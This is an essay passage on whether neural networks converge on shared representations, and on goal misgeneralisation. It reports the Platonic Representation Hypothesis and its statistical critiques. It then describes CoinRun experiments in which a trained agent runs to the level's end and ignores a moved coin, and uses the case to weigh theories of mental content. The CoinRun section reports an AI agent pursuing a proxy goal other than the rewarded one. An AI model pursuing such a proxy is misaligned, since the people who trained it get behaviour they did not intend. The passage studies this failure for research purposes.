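Networks with different designs and training data may develop similar inner states because they all represent the same world. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this is happening. They compare networks by asking which inputs each one treats as similar. For a picture of a sheep, they list the pictures that cause the most similar activity in a vision model. For the picture's caption, they list the captions that cause the most similar activity in a language model. If each list has ten items and four of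 the captions belong to pictures on the other list, the overlap is 0.4. They average this overlap over many pictures and captions.

Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on a range of tasks had more similar internal representations than those that performed badly. Better language models also represented things more like vision models did, even though in most pairs the language model had learned only from text and the vision model only from pictures. Huh and colleagues suggest that as networks take on more tasks, fewer internal representations will work for all of them. They propose that networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality", which they compare to Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances.

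*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger networks can look more alike by chance. Some measures of similarity give higher scores to layers with more units, even when the layers' activities are unrelated. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two networks with 24 and 32 layers give 768 chances of a high score, while two with 6 layers each give 36.

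To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer went with their pictures, recalculated the best match, and repeated this many times. The corrected score counts only similarity above a threshold based on what shuffled data usually produce. For example, if the best match is 0.40 and the threshold is 0.25, the corrected score is (0.40 − 0.25) ÷ (1 − 0.25) = 0.20.

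Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. On a common measure that compares the whole arrangement of states, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. On the measure that compares lists of nearest neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks are becoming more alike in which things they represent as close to one another, but not in how close they represent them. The language models came from three older families, so the result may not hold for the most capable current ones.

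*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" but asks what the networks are converging towards. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that they are becoming more alike but rejects the comparison with Plato, partly on the grounds that the supposed endpoint isn't a representation, so representations couldn't converge on it. This objection seems too quick, because two surveyors' maps can become more alike by matching the same coast better, although the coast isn't a map. But the maps could also be alike because the surveyors copied the same mistake, so their likeness doesn't show that they are accurate.

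Landau and Keren also point out that similarity measures compare how networks respond to inputs, and give the same score whatever the responses are about. Suppose two networks both group dogs at night with sheep. They might share an error about sheep, or both be accurate about sheep-like shapes. A similarity score can't distinguish these possibilities, so the disjunction problem remains. Landau and Keren think researchers also need to identify the states that carry content, and show how later processing uses them and how they contribute to success and failure.

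They take Gröger and colleagues' result to show that their worry has practical consequences. But the two problems are different, because shuffling the captions removes chance similarity, while the disjunction problem also applies to real similarity. Convergence may still be useful evidence, because a grouping that many networks share is less likely to be a quirk of one network's training.

### The coin at the end of the level

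In his argument about the frog, Fodor imagined a place where flies are the only small dark things. Researchers can train a network in a place like this and then separate the two properties.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play a video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. They call it *goal misgeneralisation* when an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but appears to pursue a different goal from the one its training rewarded.

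In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, but a simple program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50 per cent. The agent may therefore have run into most of its coins by chance. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

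The end of a level is also both further right and next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall, it kept going right on all 114 occasions. But the agent's *critic*, the component that estimates how much reward is still to come, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. Across 950 images, a visible coin made no clear difference to those estimates. The agent's movements and its critic's estimates therefore depended on different properties, and neither depended much on the coin.

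The agent did much better when just 2 per cent of its training levels had a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that placing coins anywhere in the last fifth of each training level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere in new levels. Armstrong and colleagues, who were promoting their company's method, showed an agent the new levels without any rewards. The method produced two candidate goals, and nothing in the original levels could favour one over the other. A person chose between the goals by picking one of two pictures. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent got the coin 71.70 per cent of the time.

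An agent's behaviour in a new setting can still follow a pattern. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89 per cent of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) reports a larger experiment with 108 agents, each trained to find coloured shapes and tested with 276 pairs of objects. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and goals from a first stage of training often persisted after a second. With a single score for each object, Brown and Young could predict an agent's more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of new pairs. The property that guides an agent therefore seems to depend on the features involved and the order of training, as well as on what earned the reward.

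Moving the coin shows what the agent's behaviour depends on, but it leaves open what its inner states represent. There are at least three possibilities:

- a state accurately represents where the coin is, but doesn't guide the agent's movements;
- a state falsely represents the coin as being at the end;
- the agent has no state about coins, only states about walls or directions.

Theories of content disagree about this agent much as they do about the frog. In training, going right brought a reward only because the coin was there. On a theory like Papineau's, the state that guides the agent could therefore mean that there is a coin at the end, which is false when the coin is somewhere else. The agent would then have the right goal but a false inner state. On a theory like Neander's, the state represents what the network responded to, such as the wall, so it is accurate even though the agent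 goes to the wrong place.

The critic is a clearer case of error. Training adjusts its estimates to match the reward that actually follows, so a high estimate beside a wall with no coin is wrong by the standard of its own training. But in agents of this kind, the critic only helps train the part that chooses movements. It has no effect on those movements after training, so its false estimate doesn't explain why the agent runs past the coin.

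Probes and interventions could narrow down the three possibilities. Researchers would have to train the probe on levels where the coin had moved, because in the original levels the probe couldn't distinguish "coin" from "end of the level". If the probe could decode the coin's true position from the agent's activity, but altering that activity never changed where the agent went, the agent would be carrying information that it didn't use. If the agent turned towards wherever the altered activity indicated the coin was, that activity would be guiding its movements, and researchers would have to explain why the agent had run past the real coin.
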